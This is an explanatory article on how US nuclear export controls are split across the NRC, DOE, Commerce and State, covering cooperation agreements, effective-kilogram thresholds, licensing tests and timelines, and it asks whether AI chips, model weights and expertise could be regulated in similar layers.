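# US Nuclear Export Licensing in Layers, and Whether AI Chips, Model Weights and Expertise Should Be Controlled the Same Way

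## Who controls what in American nuclear trade

US civil nuclear export law governs which reactors, fuel, parts and know-how American companies may send abroad, and on what terms. Several agencies share the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that also licenses reactors at home, handles hardware and fuel, while the Department of Energy (DOE) handles drawings, training and advice. The Commerce Department handles goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and the State Department negotiates the agreements between governments that larger deals depend on. Most of this system goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress tightened considerably in 1978.

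Goods and know-how therefore require different export permissions. Chips, trained models and skilled people are also different kinds of exports, so it matters for artificial intelligence too whether separate permissions are a sensible way to control a dangerous technology. The nuclear rules are hard to understand without some physics.

### How civil nuclear power relates to weapons

A reactor keeps a nuclear chain reaction going at a steady rate. Uranium nuclei split and give off heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more nuclei. Uranium-235 is the only natural uranium isotope that splits readily enough for this, and it makes up about 0.711 percent of mined uranium. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers want about 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share, nowadays mostly in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift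 outward. The NRC's export rule, *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* in the Code of Federal Regulations, classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20 percent and high-enriched from 20 percent up.

The awkward part is that one plant can do both jobs. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if their owner keeps feeding the product back through, and by the time the uranium has reached 4 or 5 percent the plant has already done well over half of the separation work needed for 90. The NRC rule has a unit, the "effective kilogram", that weights uranium by how far along this road it is. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more the formula is:

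effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × (enrichment as a fraction)²

A metric ton of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent comes to about 2 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.045²), as do 2.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Plutonium and uranium-233, a bomb-usable isotope that reactors can make from thorium, count at their full weight.

A weapons program can also use plutonium, which is made inside reactors. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction, but some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium is hard to use while it remains in spent fuel, because spent fuel is intensely radioactive. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or into a bomb. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, matters because a reactor that uses it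 can run on natural uranium, so a country can make plutonium without enriching uranium.

American law calls the materials of concern "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched above the natural level in uranium-235. The Atomic Energy Act also includes uranium enriched in uranium-233. The category is broad enough to cover both ordinary reactor fuel and the core of a warhead.

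After export, suppliers rely mainly on safeguards, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that the material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards can cover a single imported reactor or, if they are "full-scope", all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. Inspectors can detect and report missing plutonium, but they cannot stop a determined government from taking it.

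### Why suppliers worry separately about things and knowledge

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India had put imported hardware to a use its suppliers had not intended. In the same decade the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, returned home with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who sold the parts. Pakistan then built its own enrichment plant, without any supplier ever shipping it one.

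Nuclear equipment and nuclear knowledge call for different controls. A reactor stays where it is built, so inspectors can visit it, and the supplier can cut off its fuel. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires partners without nuclear weapons to give the United States the right to demand its material and equipment back if they explode a nuclear device or end their IAEA safeguards. There is no matching right for knowledge, and one would hardly work, because engineers cannot return what they have learned. Instead, if a partner builds a plant with sensitive nuclear technology received under an agreement (mainly non-public information about enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production), the section places the plant under the same conditions as one shipped from the United States. This is reasonable, but it depends on tracing where a design came from, which is much harder than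 counting fuel rods. Control over knowledge therefore depends much more on the initial decision to share it.

### The channels

The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* page lists three jurisdictions for exporters: DOE controls assistance, the NRC controls nuclear equipment and materials, and Commerce controls dual-use items. Two other channels operate mainly between governments, one before trade begins and one after delivery.

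| Channel | Statute and regulation | What it covers | Who decides | Who must concur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | Atomic Energy Act, Section 123 | Terms between governments for the supply of reactors, their critical parts and special nuclear material | State negotiates; the President approves | Energy. The NRC gives its views, and Congress can block the agreement by passing a law |
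| Export license | Atomic Energy Act, chiefly Sections 57a, 103 and 126–128; 10 CFR Part 110 | Nuclear facilities, equipment especially designed for them, and nuclear material | NRC | The executive branch, which for this purpose means State, Energy, Defense and Commerce |
| Technology authorization | Atomic Energy Act, Section 57b(2); 10 CFR Part 810 | Unclassified nuclear technology and assistance | Secretary of Energy | State. The NRC, Commerce and Defense have a right to consultation |
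| Subsequent arrangement | Atomic Energy Act, Section 131 | Approvals under an existing agreement, such as retransfer, reprocessing and storage of spent fuel | Secretary of Energy | State. The NRC and Defense have a right to consultation |
| Commerce license | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, Section 309(c); Export Controls Act of 2018; Export Administration Regulations | Dual-use goods of nuclear significance | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Commerce | Consultation with State, Defense and Energy |

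Concurrence is a veto. Consultation is only a right to a hearing, and the deciding agency may go ahead over the objection.

A nuclear cooperation agreement sets the terms of cooperation but does not guarantee that any will take place, according to Kerr and Nikitin (2026) in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress. They list 26 agreements, including one with the European Atomic Energy Community, which covers 27 countries, and one with the IAEA. The newest in their table, with Thailand, came into force in July 2025.

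The NRC controls exports of physical objects. Under its rule, to export means "to physically transfer nuclear equipment or material" to someone in a foreign country. The controlled items range from whole reactors and enrichment plants to coolant pumps, fuel and nuclear-grade graphite. They do not include the steam turbine, which the rule leaves out of its definition of a reactor facility. The NRC is independent, but it must refuse any export application that the executive branch does not recommend for approval. It can also withhold a license that the executive branch has recommended if the Commission cannot make the findings that the Act requires.

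The Department of Energy's control on know-how, Section 57b, forbids a kind of conduct, while the NRC rule lists goods. According to the department's *Part 810 Conference* page, people may take part in making special nuclear material abroad, "directly or indirectly", only with the Secretary's authorization. They can take part by providing a blueprint, a computer code or a week of training. Nothing has to cross the border for the control to apply, so a conversation with a foreign engineer in an office in Pittsburgh can fall under it. An NRC license must not be "inimical to the common defense and security", while the know-how rule, *Grant of specific authorization* in the Code of Federal Regulations, refers to the "interest of the United States" and has the Secretary weigh political and economic interests alongside security.

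The NRC and DOE each grant both general and specific permission. An NRC general license covers a whole class of exports without an application, while the NRC issues a specific license to a named applicant after review. DOE's general and specific authorizations work in much the same way. DOE keeps a list of generally authorized destinations, and exporters may send most nuclear technology to them without applying.

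When a partner later wants to do something that requires U.S. consent under its agreement, the United States responds through a subsequent arrangement. Section 131, under *Subsequent arrangements* in the U.S. Code, requires DOE to publish a notice in the Federal Register with a written finding that the step is not inimical to the common defense and security, and then to wait at least fifteen days.

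Commerce controls the remaining goods, which have an ordinary market but would also be useful to a bomb program. These goods make up the Nuclear Referral List, as named in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Nuclear nonproliferation* rule. One example is maraging steel, a very strong alloy that also makes good centrifuge rotors. Commerce also controls bulk zirconium, reactor simulators and process control systems.

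Controls on goods and know-how are less separate than the table suggests. The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) takes the scope of controlled technology from the NRC's equipment lists, so the choice of controlled equipment largely determines which technology is controlled. It also notes that an export license for a component may cover some of the related technology. The State Department has a role in all four channels under the Atomic Energy Act, either as negotiator or with a veto. Applicants deal with separate agencies, but to a fair extent the same departments review requests in every channel.

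It isn't clear that anyone designed the system as a whole. An older study by the law firm Pillsbury compared it with the Russian, Japanese, South Korean and French regimes. The study described the American system as a patchwork that had grown up in layers, and found that most of the other countries use a single agency to license both nuclear goods and nuclear technology. This is largely because the American rules began about three decades before the main supplier countries started to coordinate theirs. That history is a weak argument for the layers, so a defense of them has to rest on what they do.

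### One sale through every channel

Suppose an American company wants to sell a power reactor to a utility abroad. It can hand out brochures freely. Before it shares non-public design data in a bid, it needs a technology authorization, which is general if the country is on DOE's list and specific if not. Before the reactor vessel can ship, a cooperation agreement must be in force and the NRC must have issued an export license. According to the government's exporter guide *Company Files for Part 110 Export License with NRC*, the State Department obtains assurances from the foreign government for that license. The fuel needs its own license, because an equipment license doesn't authorize the export of material. The Commerce Department controls exports of the simulator and the control systems. Training the operators also falls under the technology authorization. If the utility later wants to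 send its spent fuel to a third country for reprocessing, its government must ask the US government for approval, and DOE handles the request through a subsequent arrangement.

Know-how comes first in this sequence, and the heavy equipment may follow years later. The buyer's engineers may already have studied the drawings by the time the NRC decides whether to license the vessel's export.

### The same question for AI

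An accelerator chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI in bulk. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model using large amounts of data, and for the most advanced models it occupies many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which means loading the weights onto chips and using it. AI expertise is the knowledge needed to train, adapt or operate these models, and it is found in documents, code and people. BIS, which licenses maraging steel, also controls the export of AI chips under the same Export Administration Regulations (from here on, the Commerce export rules).

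A chip is a physical product and an engineer's experience is knowledge, but model weights are harder to classify because they can be copied like a document and yet do work like a machine. A government can separate controls on goods from controls on know-how by writing different rules for each and leaving both to one agency, or it can also divide them between agencies, as the United States did for nuclear trade. Does either kind of separation make nuclear exports easier to control, and would it do the same for AI?

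## What a cooperation agreement unlocks, and what moves without one

In the reactor sale sketched above, the vessel and the fuel had to wait for a cooperation agreement, while the drawings, the training and the simulator did not. This is because one criterion in the NRC's *Export licensing criteria*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires two kinds of export to fall under the terms of an agreement: a nuclear facility, and more than 0.003 effective kilograms of special nuclear material. Plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238 is exempt. That isotope gives off so much heat that it makes very poor bomb material, and engineers use it to power spacecraft.

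The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* describes the requirement more loosely, saying that it "generally" applies to "significant transfers". The exceptions are wide, and a country without an agreement can still buy a lot from the United States.

### What counts as a facility

The requirement comes from several places in the Atomic Energy Act. Section 123 bars cooperation under several other sections until an agreement exists, including Section 54, on sending special nuclear material abroad, and Sections 103 and 104, on commercial and research reactors. Section 103d allows the NRC to license a facility for export only under such an agreement or under Section 109, which deals with components. Section 54 contains the plutonium-238 exception and also lets small exempted quantities go abroad without an agreement. The 0.003 figure appears to be the NRC's own.

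"Facility" means more here than a whole plant. By the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations, it takes in reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, but also four major components of a reactor:

- the pressure vessel, which holds the core
- the primary coolant pump
- the machine that loads and unloads fuel while the reactor runs
- the complete control rod system

A coolant pump on its own legally counts as a facility, so a company can't export one without a cooperation agreement. A steam generator is much larger but counts only as a component. The definition of an enrichment facility also covers any device that can separate uranium isotopes, and important parts especially designed for such a device, so a single centrifuge seems to count.

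Plants that make heavy water or fabricate fuel are not facilities in this sense, because they don't produce special nuclear material. As the definitions read, exporting one therefore doesn't require a cooperation agreement. It still requires an NRC license, and the Commissioners, rather than their staff, must review any export that would help a buyer produce heavy water.

### The effective kilogram, worked through

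Since effective kilograms are mass times the square of the enrichment, the amount of uranium that reaches the threshold is:

mass in kilograms = 0.003 ÷ (enrichment as a fraction)²

For power reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, this gives 0.003 ÷ 0.045², or about 1.5 kilograms. At 19.75 percent, just under the threshold for high-enriched uranium, it gives 0.003 ÷ 0.1975², or about 77 grams.

| Material | Mass at the threshold | Uranium-235 in it |
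|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 1 percent | 30 kg | 300 g |
| Uranium at 4.5 percent (power reactors) | 1.48 kg | 67 g |
| Uranium at 19.75 percent (research reactors, some newer power reactor designs) | 77 g | 15 g |
| Uranium at 90 percent (weapons) | 3.7 g | 3.3 g |
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 3 g | none |

The last column shows the effect of squaring the enrichment. Multiplying mass by enrichment once gives the weight of uranium-235. Multiplying by enrichment again discounts the uranium-235 according to how diluted it is, so doubling the enrichment cuts the permitted mass to a quarter. Below 1 percent, where the formula would give very small numbers, the NRC uses a flat factor of 0.0001. This is the square of 1 percent, so the scale has no jump at that point.

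The unit measures how directly usable the material is in a bomb, not how much bomb material an owner of centrifuges could get out of it. A metric ton of reactor fuel counts as no more than 2.5 kilograms, but a government with an enrichment plant could extract roughly 40 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium from it. The unit is a better guide for buyers who cannot enrich uranium.

This hardly matters for the agreement requirement, because the threshold is so low. A single fuel rod for a large pressurized-water reactor holds somewhat more than 1.5 kilograms of uranium, and the core has about 50,000 rods. The IAEA takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and the threshold is 3 grams. The rule therefore covers all commercial trade in enriched fuel, but not laboratory samples, calibration standards or instruments.

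Even smaller amounts need no application. An NRC general license covers shipments of up to 0.001 effective kilograms to most countries, which is just under half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. Between that and 1.48 kilograms, the exporter needs a specific license but no agreement, and above 1.48 kilograms it needs both. The general license also has a yearly ceiling of 0.1 effective kilograms per country, which is 33 times the agreement threshold. In principle, an exporter could send 100 grams of plutonium a year to a country with no agreement, one gram at a time, though that is still a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb. An exporter also may not use a general license if it has reason to believe the buyer will use the material in enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production, unless an agreement authorizes that work.

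### What a country without an agreement can buy

A company can export most reactor parts other than the four major components without a cooperation agreement, as long as it exports them separately. These parts include the internals that support the core, control rod drive mechanisms and steam generators. Kerr and Nikitin trace this route from Section 103d to Section 109. The recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on the item, keep it out of any work on nuclear explosives, and ask the United States before passing it on. These are some of the main promises in a cooperation agreement, but they cover one item instead of a whole trading relationship. The United States gives up the rest of Section 123, including the right to demand the goods back after a nuclear test.

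The Code of Federal Regulations' *General license for the export of nuclear reactor components* lets exporters send these reactor parts to 35 destinations without an application. One of them, New Zealand, has no cooperation agreement. It has no reactors either, but the general license also covers partly made parts that a company sends abroad for finishing or repair.

Heavy water and reactor-grade graphite can be exported without a cooperation agreement, which is a little surprising given what India did with American heavy water. The general license for heavy water covers up to 50 kilograms per shipment and 1,000 kilograms per year to any one country. The Indian reactor held about 20 tons, so an order that size would need a specific license, and the NRC would ask for the same kinds of assurances as it does for components.

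Byproduct material faces an even lighter test. The term mostly means substances that became radioactive in a reactor, such as the cobalt-60 that hospitals use to treat cancer. For a specific license, the NRC generally asks only whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security", and it applies the same test to natural uranium for non-nuclear uses. Natural uranium for reactors has to meet more of the NRC's criteria, but the requirement for a cooperation agreement does not mention it.

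Technology is the largest exception. Kerr and Nikitin note that neither a technology authorization nor the sharing of most nuclear information requires a cooperation agreement. The Energy Department considers whether an agreement exists when it decides on an authorization, but it can approve the authorization without one. Commerce's dual-use goods don't need an agreement either. Sharing restricted data does require one. Restricted data is information that the government has not declassified about weapons design, producing special nuclear material or using that material for energy.

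With the right permission for each, a utility in a country with no agreement could lawfully receive reactor drawings, operator training, a simulator and a set of steam generators, but not the pressure vessel or the fuel. The drawings are exempt from the stricter precondition, which may seem surprising because a supplier can cut off fuel but cannot take back knowledge. The arrangement makes more sense if the agreement's main purpose is to set terms for things that inspectors can count and the United States can later claim back. The decision whether to share the knowledge is then left almost entirely to the Energy Department.

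### A reactor in pieces

The general license for components lets companies export without applying, but they cannot use it to avoid the agreement requirement by shipping a reactor in parts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the license does not authorize "essentially complete reactors through piecemeal exports of facility components". If separate shipments, such as internals one month and steam generators the next, would add up to an essentially complete reactor, the exporter needs a facility license, and therefore an agreement.

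It is hard to tell how much this rule restricts exports. The vessel, the coolant pumps, the fuelling machine and the control rod system already count as facilities, so nobody could assemble a reactor from the remaining parts alone. More likely, a buyer would get the vessel from a South Korean or Japanese manufacturer and nearly everything else from the United States. The rule gives no percentage, dollar value or period of time for "essentially complete", and it does not address parts that arrive from several American companies at once. Exporters report their shipments to the NRC yearly, so the Commission can add them up only after the parts have left.

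The rule matters less than it seems to, though, because all but one of the 35 destinations have a cooperation agreement, and for them it only sends the exporter back to a full NRC review. It would block the sale only for New Zealand. For countries off the list, the NRC sees a separate application for the parts and can notice for itself that they are adding up to a reactor.

### Necessary, not sufficient, and no promise to trade

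An agreement is required to export facilities and all but tiny amounts of special nuclear material, but each export still needs its own license or authorization. Press coverage often misses this and treats a new agreement as though the two governments had agreed on a reactor sale. For facilities and fuel, the NRC asks the executive branch to confirm that the particular export falls under the agreement's terms. This check matters because agreements differ in scope. The Act has a separate procedure for limited ones, such as those that cover no nuclear material or only very small reactors.

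The United States had an approved nuclear cooperation agreement with China for more than twelve years before the NRC could license a reactor export under it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Congress approved the agreement in 1985 but prohibited licenses until the President certified that China would use the items only for peaceful purposes and reported on China's nonproliferation policies. Congress also suspended nuclear cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and licensing became possible only that March.

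An agreement does not oblige anyone to buy or sell. Indonesia first signed one in 1960 and still has no nuclear power plant. The United Arab Emirates' agreement came into force on December 17, 2009, and ten days later the country chose a South Korean consortium to build its reactors. American companies still got some of the business because the Korean design used American coolant pumps and other parts. The NRC defines those pumps as facilities, so the agreement mattered to the sale even though an American reactor vendor had lost it.

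### How many agreements there are

The United States has 26 agreements in force, covering 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan, a count The Foreign Service Journal (2026) also gives. Twenty-three of the countries have their own agreements, and the other 27 are covered through the European Atomic Energy Community. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a new agreement. If the agreement meets all of Section 123's conditions, it then comes into force unless Congress has passed a law to block it. A 27th agreement, with Saudi Arabia, was under review in early December 2026. Its opponents in the Senate expected a vote within days on blocking it, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to come into force later that month.

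President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), directs the Secretary of State to seek 20 or more new cooperation agreements before the 120th Congress ends in early January 2029. Twenty would raise the total by about three quarters. The order requires the Secretary to pursue the agreements but not to conclude them, since the other governments have to agree too.

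Progress has been slow. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin listed no agreement in force that the United States had signed after the order. The official announcement, *United States And Thailand Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Enters Into Force* (Scoop, 2025), presented that agreement as supporting the order, but the two governments had signed it on January 14, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration.

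The order also directs the Secretary to renegotiate agreements that expire within ten years. Many renew automatically. The European agreement's 30-year term ended in April 2026, and it now renews every five years. Japan's continues until one side ends it. Five others have no automatic renewal: Argentina's expires in October 2027, those with Ukraine, Brazil and Kazakhstan in 2029, and Indonesia's in 2031. If Argentina's lapsed, the NRC could no longer license new exports of fuel or major reactor components for Argentine plants under the agreement, but safeguards would continue on what American companies had already sent.

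## The tests an export license must pass

A cooperation agreement makes reactor and fuel exports possible, but the NRC must still test each export that needs a specific license. Congress wrote most of the tests into Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act in 1978. The NRC's criteria repeat them almost word for word, but the numbering differs at the sixth item. Section 127's sixth criterion concerns technology, whereas paragraph (a)(6) of the NRC's list is the full-scope safeguards test from Section 128.

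| Test | Atomic Energy Act | Facilities, uranium and special nuclear material | Components, heavy water and graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards on the export | 127(1) | (a)(1) | (b)(1) |
| No explosive use | 127(2) | (a)(2) | (b)(2) |
| Adequate physical security | 127(3) | (a)(3) | none |
| US consent to retransfer | 127(4) | (a)(4) | (b)(3) |
| US consent to reprocessing | 127(5) | (a)(5) | none |
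| Same conditions on the products of sensitive nuclear technology | 127(6) | none | none |
| Full-scope safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states | 128 | (a)(6) | none |
| Cooperation agreement | 54, 103, 123 | (a)(7) | none |
| Not inimical to the common defense and security | 126 and others | (a)(8) | (b)(4) |
| Extra conditions on highly enriched uranium | 134 | (a)(9) | none |

The last column gives the tests for components under Section 109, which are fewer.

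### What the buyer's government must promise

The safeguards test, (a)(1), takes its standard from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article III(2), suppliers may send nuclear material or specialized equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards will apply. The usual evidence is the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. As worded in the Code of Federal Regulations, the test also covers whatever the United States has already exported under the same cooperation agreement, and any special nuclear material used or produced in those exports. Reviewing an application for new fuel therefore includes checking that safeguards apply to fuel supplied earlier under that agreement.

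The ban on explosive use, (a)(2), also applies to earlier exports. It covers research on nuclear explosives as well as the devices themselves, and it makes no exception for "peaceful" explosions, which is what India called its 1974 test. The evidence that a country meets this requirement is a promise in its cooperation agreement and, for most countries, membership of the NPT.

The physical security test, (a)(3), addresses threats from thieves and saboteurs more than from governments. The NRC accepts protection comparable to what the IAEA recommends. It relies on a written assurance from the recipient government and on what American officials learn from visits and exchanges. The NRC judges the country as a whole rather than each plant.

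Under (a)(4), the buyer needs American consent before it sends the export to another country, and under (a)(5) before it reprocesses the fuel or alters it after use in a reactor. Clauses in the cooperation agreement are the evidence that both tests are met. For spent fuel, both tests depend on where the fuel came from, so if a utility burned Russian fuel in an American reactor, the wording of neither would cover the resulting plutonium. Section 123 closes this gap by requiring the agreement to cover plutonium made in an exported reactor as well.

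Congress also made an exception to the consent tests for an important customer, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose old agreement did not satisfy them. Exports could continue for two years while the two sides negotiated, and the President could then extend that period a year at a time if he found it necessary. The notes in the U.S. Code list sixteen executive orders, from 1980 to 1995, that granted these extensions. A new agreement came into force in 1996.

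Section 127's last condition is for exports of sensitive nuclear technology. Like Section 123, it covers whatever the recipient makes with the technology, which must meet the first five conditions. Those products don't exist yet, so the evidence has to be a commitment about them. The NRC doesn't license technology, so its criteria omit this condition, and the Energy Department has to apply it when authorizing a transfer.

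### Safeguards on the whole country

Section 128 adds a test that concerns the country more than the shipment. A non-nuclear-weapon state must have full-scope safeguards at the time of the export. The category follows the NPT, which counts only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel therefore count as non-nuclear-weapon states despite their arsenals, and they fail the test because they keep some plants outside safeguards. In 2006 Congress allowed the President to waive the test for India. The President can also waive it for a particular export, subject to review by Congress.

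This is the easiest test to check, because a country either has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force or does not, and the NPT obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude one. Passing the test does not rule out secret nuclear work. Iraq had such an agreement throughout the 1980s while it worked secretly on enrichment, and inspectors mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which supplements the safeguards agreement and gives inspectors more information and wider access. Section 128 predates the protocol and does not require it.

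### "Not inimical"

The NRC must also find that the export "is not inimical to the common defense and security", a phrase the Act doesn't define. This is the vaguest of the tests and probably the most powerful, since an export can meet every other criterion and still fail this one. The Act requires the NRC to grant a license once an application meets the legal requirements, so an official who objects to a sale that meets the other criteria has to base the objection on this test.

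For facilities, the NRC also has to find that the export poses no unreasonable risk to public health and safety "in the United States". In 1980 the NRC licensed Westinghouse to export a reactor to Bataan in the Philippines, not far from a volcano, and declined to weigh the health and safety risks to people living there. A federal appeals court upheld the license the following year, but the plant never operated. Because the test covers only risks in the United States, an American export license still does not certify that a reactor will be safe in the country that receives it.

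### Highly enriched uranium

Research reactors have traditionally run on highly enriched uranium, and some producers of medical isotopes have irradiated targets (small pieces of uranium) made from it. Congress added tests for these exports in 1992. For a research or test reactor, the NRC must determine that:

- no fuel or target below 20 percent enrichment can be used in that reactor
- the recipient has promised to switch as soon as one can
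- the United States is actively developing one for it

An alternative "can be used" only if an Energy Department program has qualified it and it would allow the large majority of the reactor's experiments without "a large percentage increase" in operating costs. The rule sets no threshold for a large increase.

These conditions are unusual because they are meant to make the export unnecessary. A reactor operator who wants American highly enriched uranium has to agree to stop using it later. But other countries can sell it too, which weakens the conditions. German researchers designed their FRM II reactor for highly enriched fuel despite American objections, and got the uranium from Russia.

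The rule still has a separate, easier track for medical isotopes. A 2012 law required exports under that track to end once the government certified that hospitals could get enough isotopes made without highly enriched uranium, which it did in late 2021.

### The lighter tests for components

For equipment that does not count as a facility, such as a steam generator, the NRC applies only the four tests in the table's last column. The safeguards test here covers only the item itself, not earlier exports.

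It makes sense to leave out consent to reprocessing, since a steam generator can't be reprocessed. The missing requirement for full-scope safeguards is harder to defend. As written, the criteria would let a country with a secret or openly unsafeguarded program buy reactor parts as long as it put those parts under safeguards. In practice the gap is smaller, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries coordinate their rules, has required full-scope safeguards for this kind of equipment too since 1992 (with an exception for India since 2008). The executive branch can insist on that policy through its judgment on the application, but because it is only a policy, a later administration could relax it without going to Congress.

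### From application to license

The exporter sends NRC Form 7 and a fee to the NRC's Office of International Programs. According to *Company Files for Part 110 Export License with NRC*, if the export is a facility or nuclear material, the NRC then asks the State Department to coordinate the executive branch's review. State obtains assurances from the buyer's government that the recipients are authorized to have the goods and will hold them under the cooperation agreement. These assurances apply the agreement's general promises to a particular shipment.

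The executive branch then sends the NRC its judgment. Under Section 126 (*Export licensing procedures* in the U.S. Code), State must address how far the export meets the criteria and how well the partner has kept to its agreement. For minor exports, State can instead declare a whole category harmless because it "lacks significance for nuclear explosive purposes".

The NRC starts its own review when the application arrives, without waiting for the other agencies, and it can send them questions. Its findings rest on "a reasonable judgment of the assurances provided" and on other information the US government has. The Act neither requires nor forbids the Commission to visit the country. Most of the evidence is therefore diplomatic documents, and the license depends on what a government has said it will do, although IAEA inspectors will later check some of those promises.

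The Act sets time limits for both sides. If each takes as long as it may, the calendar looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The executive branch receives the application |
| 60 | Its judgment is due, unless the Secretary of State allows more time in the national interest and notifies Congress |
| 120 | The NRC must have acted, or must explain the delay to the applicant in writing |
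| 180 | The President may authorize the export by executive order if the NRC still hasn't acted |

The last deadline moves later if the NRC has opened public proceedings, or if it put further questions to the executive branch within its first 60 days. Missing a deadline never results in automatic approval. A late agency has to send a letter, which seems a mild penalty, and the President's power to step in is too cumbersome for routine cases.

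### Who decides, and when nobody has to

NRC staff handle ordinary applications. The NRC's *Review of License Applications* reserves the more sensitive ones for the Commissioners, of whom there are five when every seat is full. Besides heavy water production, these include:

- any facility, even a single coolant pump
- more than 5 effective kilograms of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, which is about 6.2 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent
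- exports that assist enrichment, reprocessing, advanced reactors or the making of plutonium fuel
- the first export to a country since March 10, 1978 of uranium or special nuclear material for nuclear use
- first exports above fairly low limits to countries on the NRC's embargoed and restricted lists
- anything that raises a significant policy issue

The Commissioners do not have to review exports of natural and low-enriched uranium to the European Atomic Energy Community, Britain or Japan for enrichment up to 5 percent. Without this exception, they would often have to review routine business between enrichment companies.

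The Act also lets the NRC save work in two ways. The NRC can make a single finding for several similar applications from the same country, or it can find that there is "no material changed circumstance" since the last export it approved there. The second option replaces the full set of findings, so a regular customer does not have to prove everything again.

Under a general license, the exporter does not file Form 7, pay an application fee or wait for a review of the shipment. The company decides whether the goods, quantity and destination fit the license, and it is responsible for any mistake. According to an NRC notice in the Federal Register (2018), companies that export nuclear facilities, equipment and certain non-nuclear materials must report every quarter, whether they use a general or a specific license. Exporters of reactor components must file these reports in addition to the yearly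 report.

### A batch of fuel for Mexico

Laguna Verde, Mexico's only nuclear power plant, has two General Electric reactors. Suppose an American fabricator wants to send it fresh fuel containing 20 metric tons of uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. That comes to 20,000 × 0.045², or 40.5 effective kilograms. This is 13,500 times the threshold for needing a cooperation agreement and far too much for a general license.

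The company files Form 7, and State asks the Mexican government for its confirmation. Mexico's agreement with the United States, in force since 2022, satisfies (a)(7) and contains the promises on explosive use, retransfer and reprocessing. Mexico's 1973 full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA satisfies both (a)(1) and (a)(6). The physical security requirements are light because the IAEA puts fuel of this enrichment in its lowest category of protection. The tests for highly enriched uranium do not apply.

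The last test is the "not inimical" finding. The executive branch has little reason to object to a customer that American companies have supplied for decades. The fuel is neither a facility nor a first export, so the application can stay with NRC staff, who may be able to rely on the finding of no changed circumstance. If both reviews meet their time limits, the company should have its license within about four months. After that, the Energy Department and the NRC track the material in a joint national system.

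The file might contain no new facts about Mexico, but it is useful when something has changed. If Mexico had ended its safeguards agreement, or if inspectors could not account for earlier American fuel, the application would fail several tests at once, and the plant would have to find fuel elsewhere or eventually shut down. This sort of control suits fuel because the customer has to keep buying more, whereas a pressure vessel goes through the tests only once.

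### What Congress added in 2024

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the development of new reactors, has a section on exports. As the U.S. Code records it, the section only requires the NRC to notify five congressional committees after it has issued certain licenses. This does not add another test, because there is no waiting period and Congress gets no new power to stop the export.

The duty applies if the destination has no Additional Protocol in its safeguards arrangements, or has not joined the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on protecting such material from theft and sabotage. Argentina and Brazil both have cooperation agreements but have long declined to sign an Additional Protocol.

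Few exports are likely to qualify, however. The section covers fresh fuel that contains special nuclear material, reactors that use such fuel, and equipment for reprocessing or for separating plutonium or uranium-233. It leaves out low-enriched uranium, which excludes ordinary power reactors and most newer designs, whose developers plan to use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. It also leaves out equipment for enriching uranium, which is odd because so much of the concern about proliferation centers on that equipment.

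Under a similar but older rule, from 1998, the President must notify Congress when the NRC licenses nuclear exports to a country outside NATO that has detonated a nuclear device. The notice must include details of the goods, the American suppliers and the delivery dates. Neither provision changes what an exporter has to prove.

### The 2026 revision of Part 110

A broader change may come from the NRC itself. On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the Commission to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. One of the resulting projects is "Revisions to Export Requirement", docket NRC-2025-1468. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the NRC says the project is meant to streamline Part 110 and that it expects savings for both the agency and industry, but it gives no specifics.

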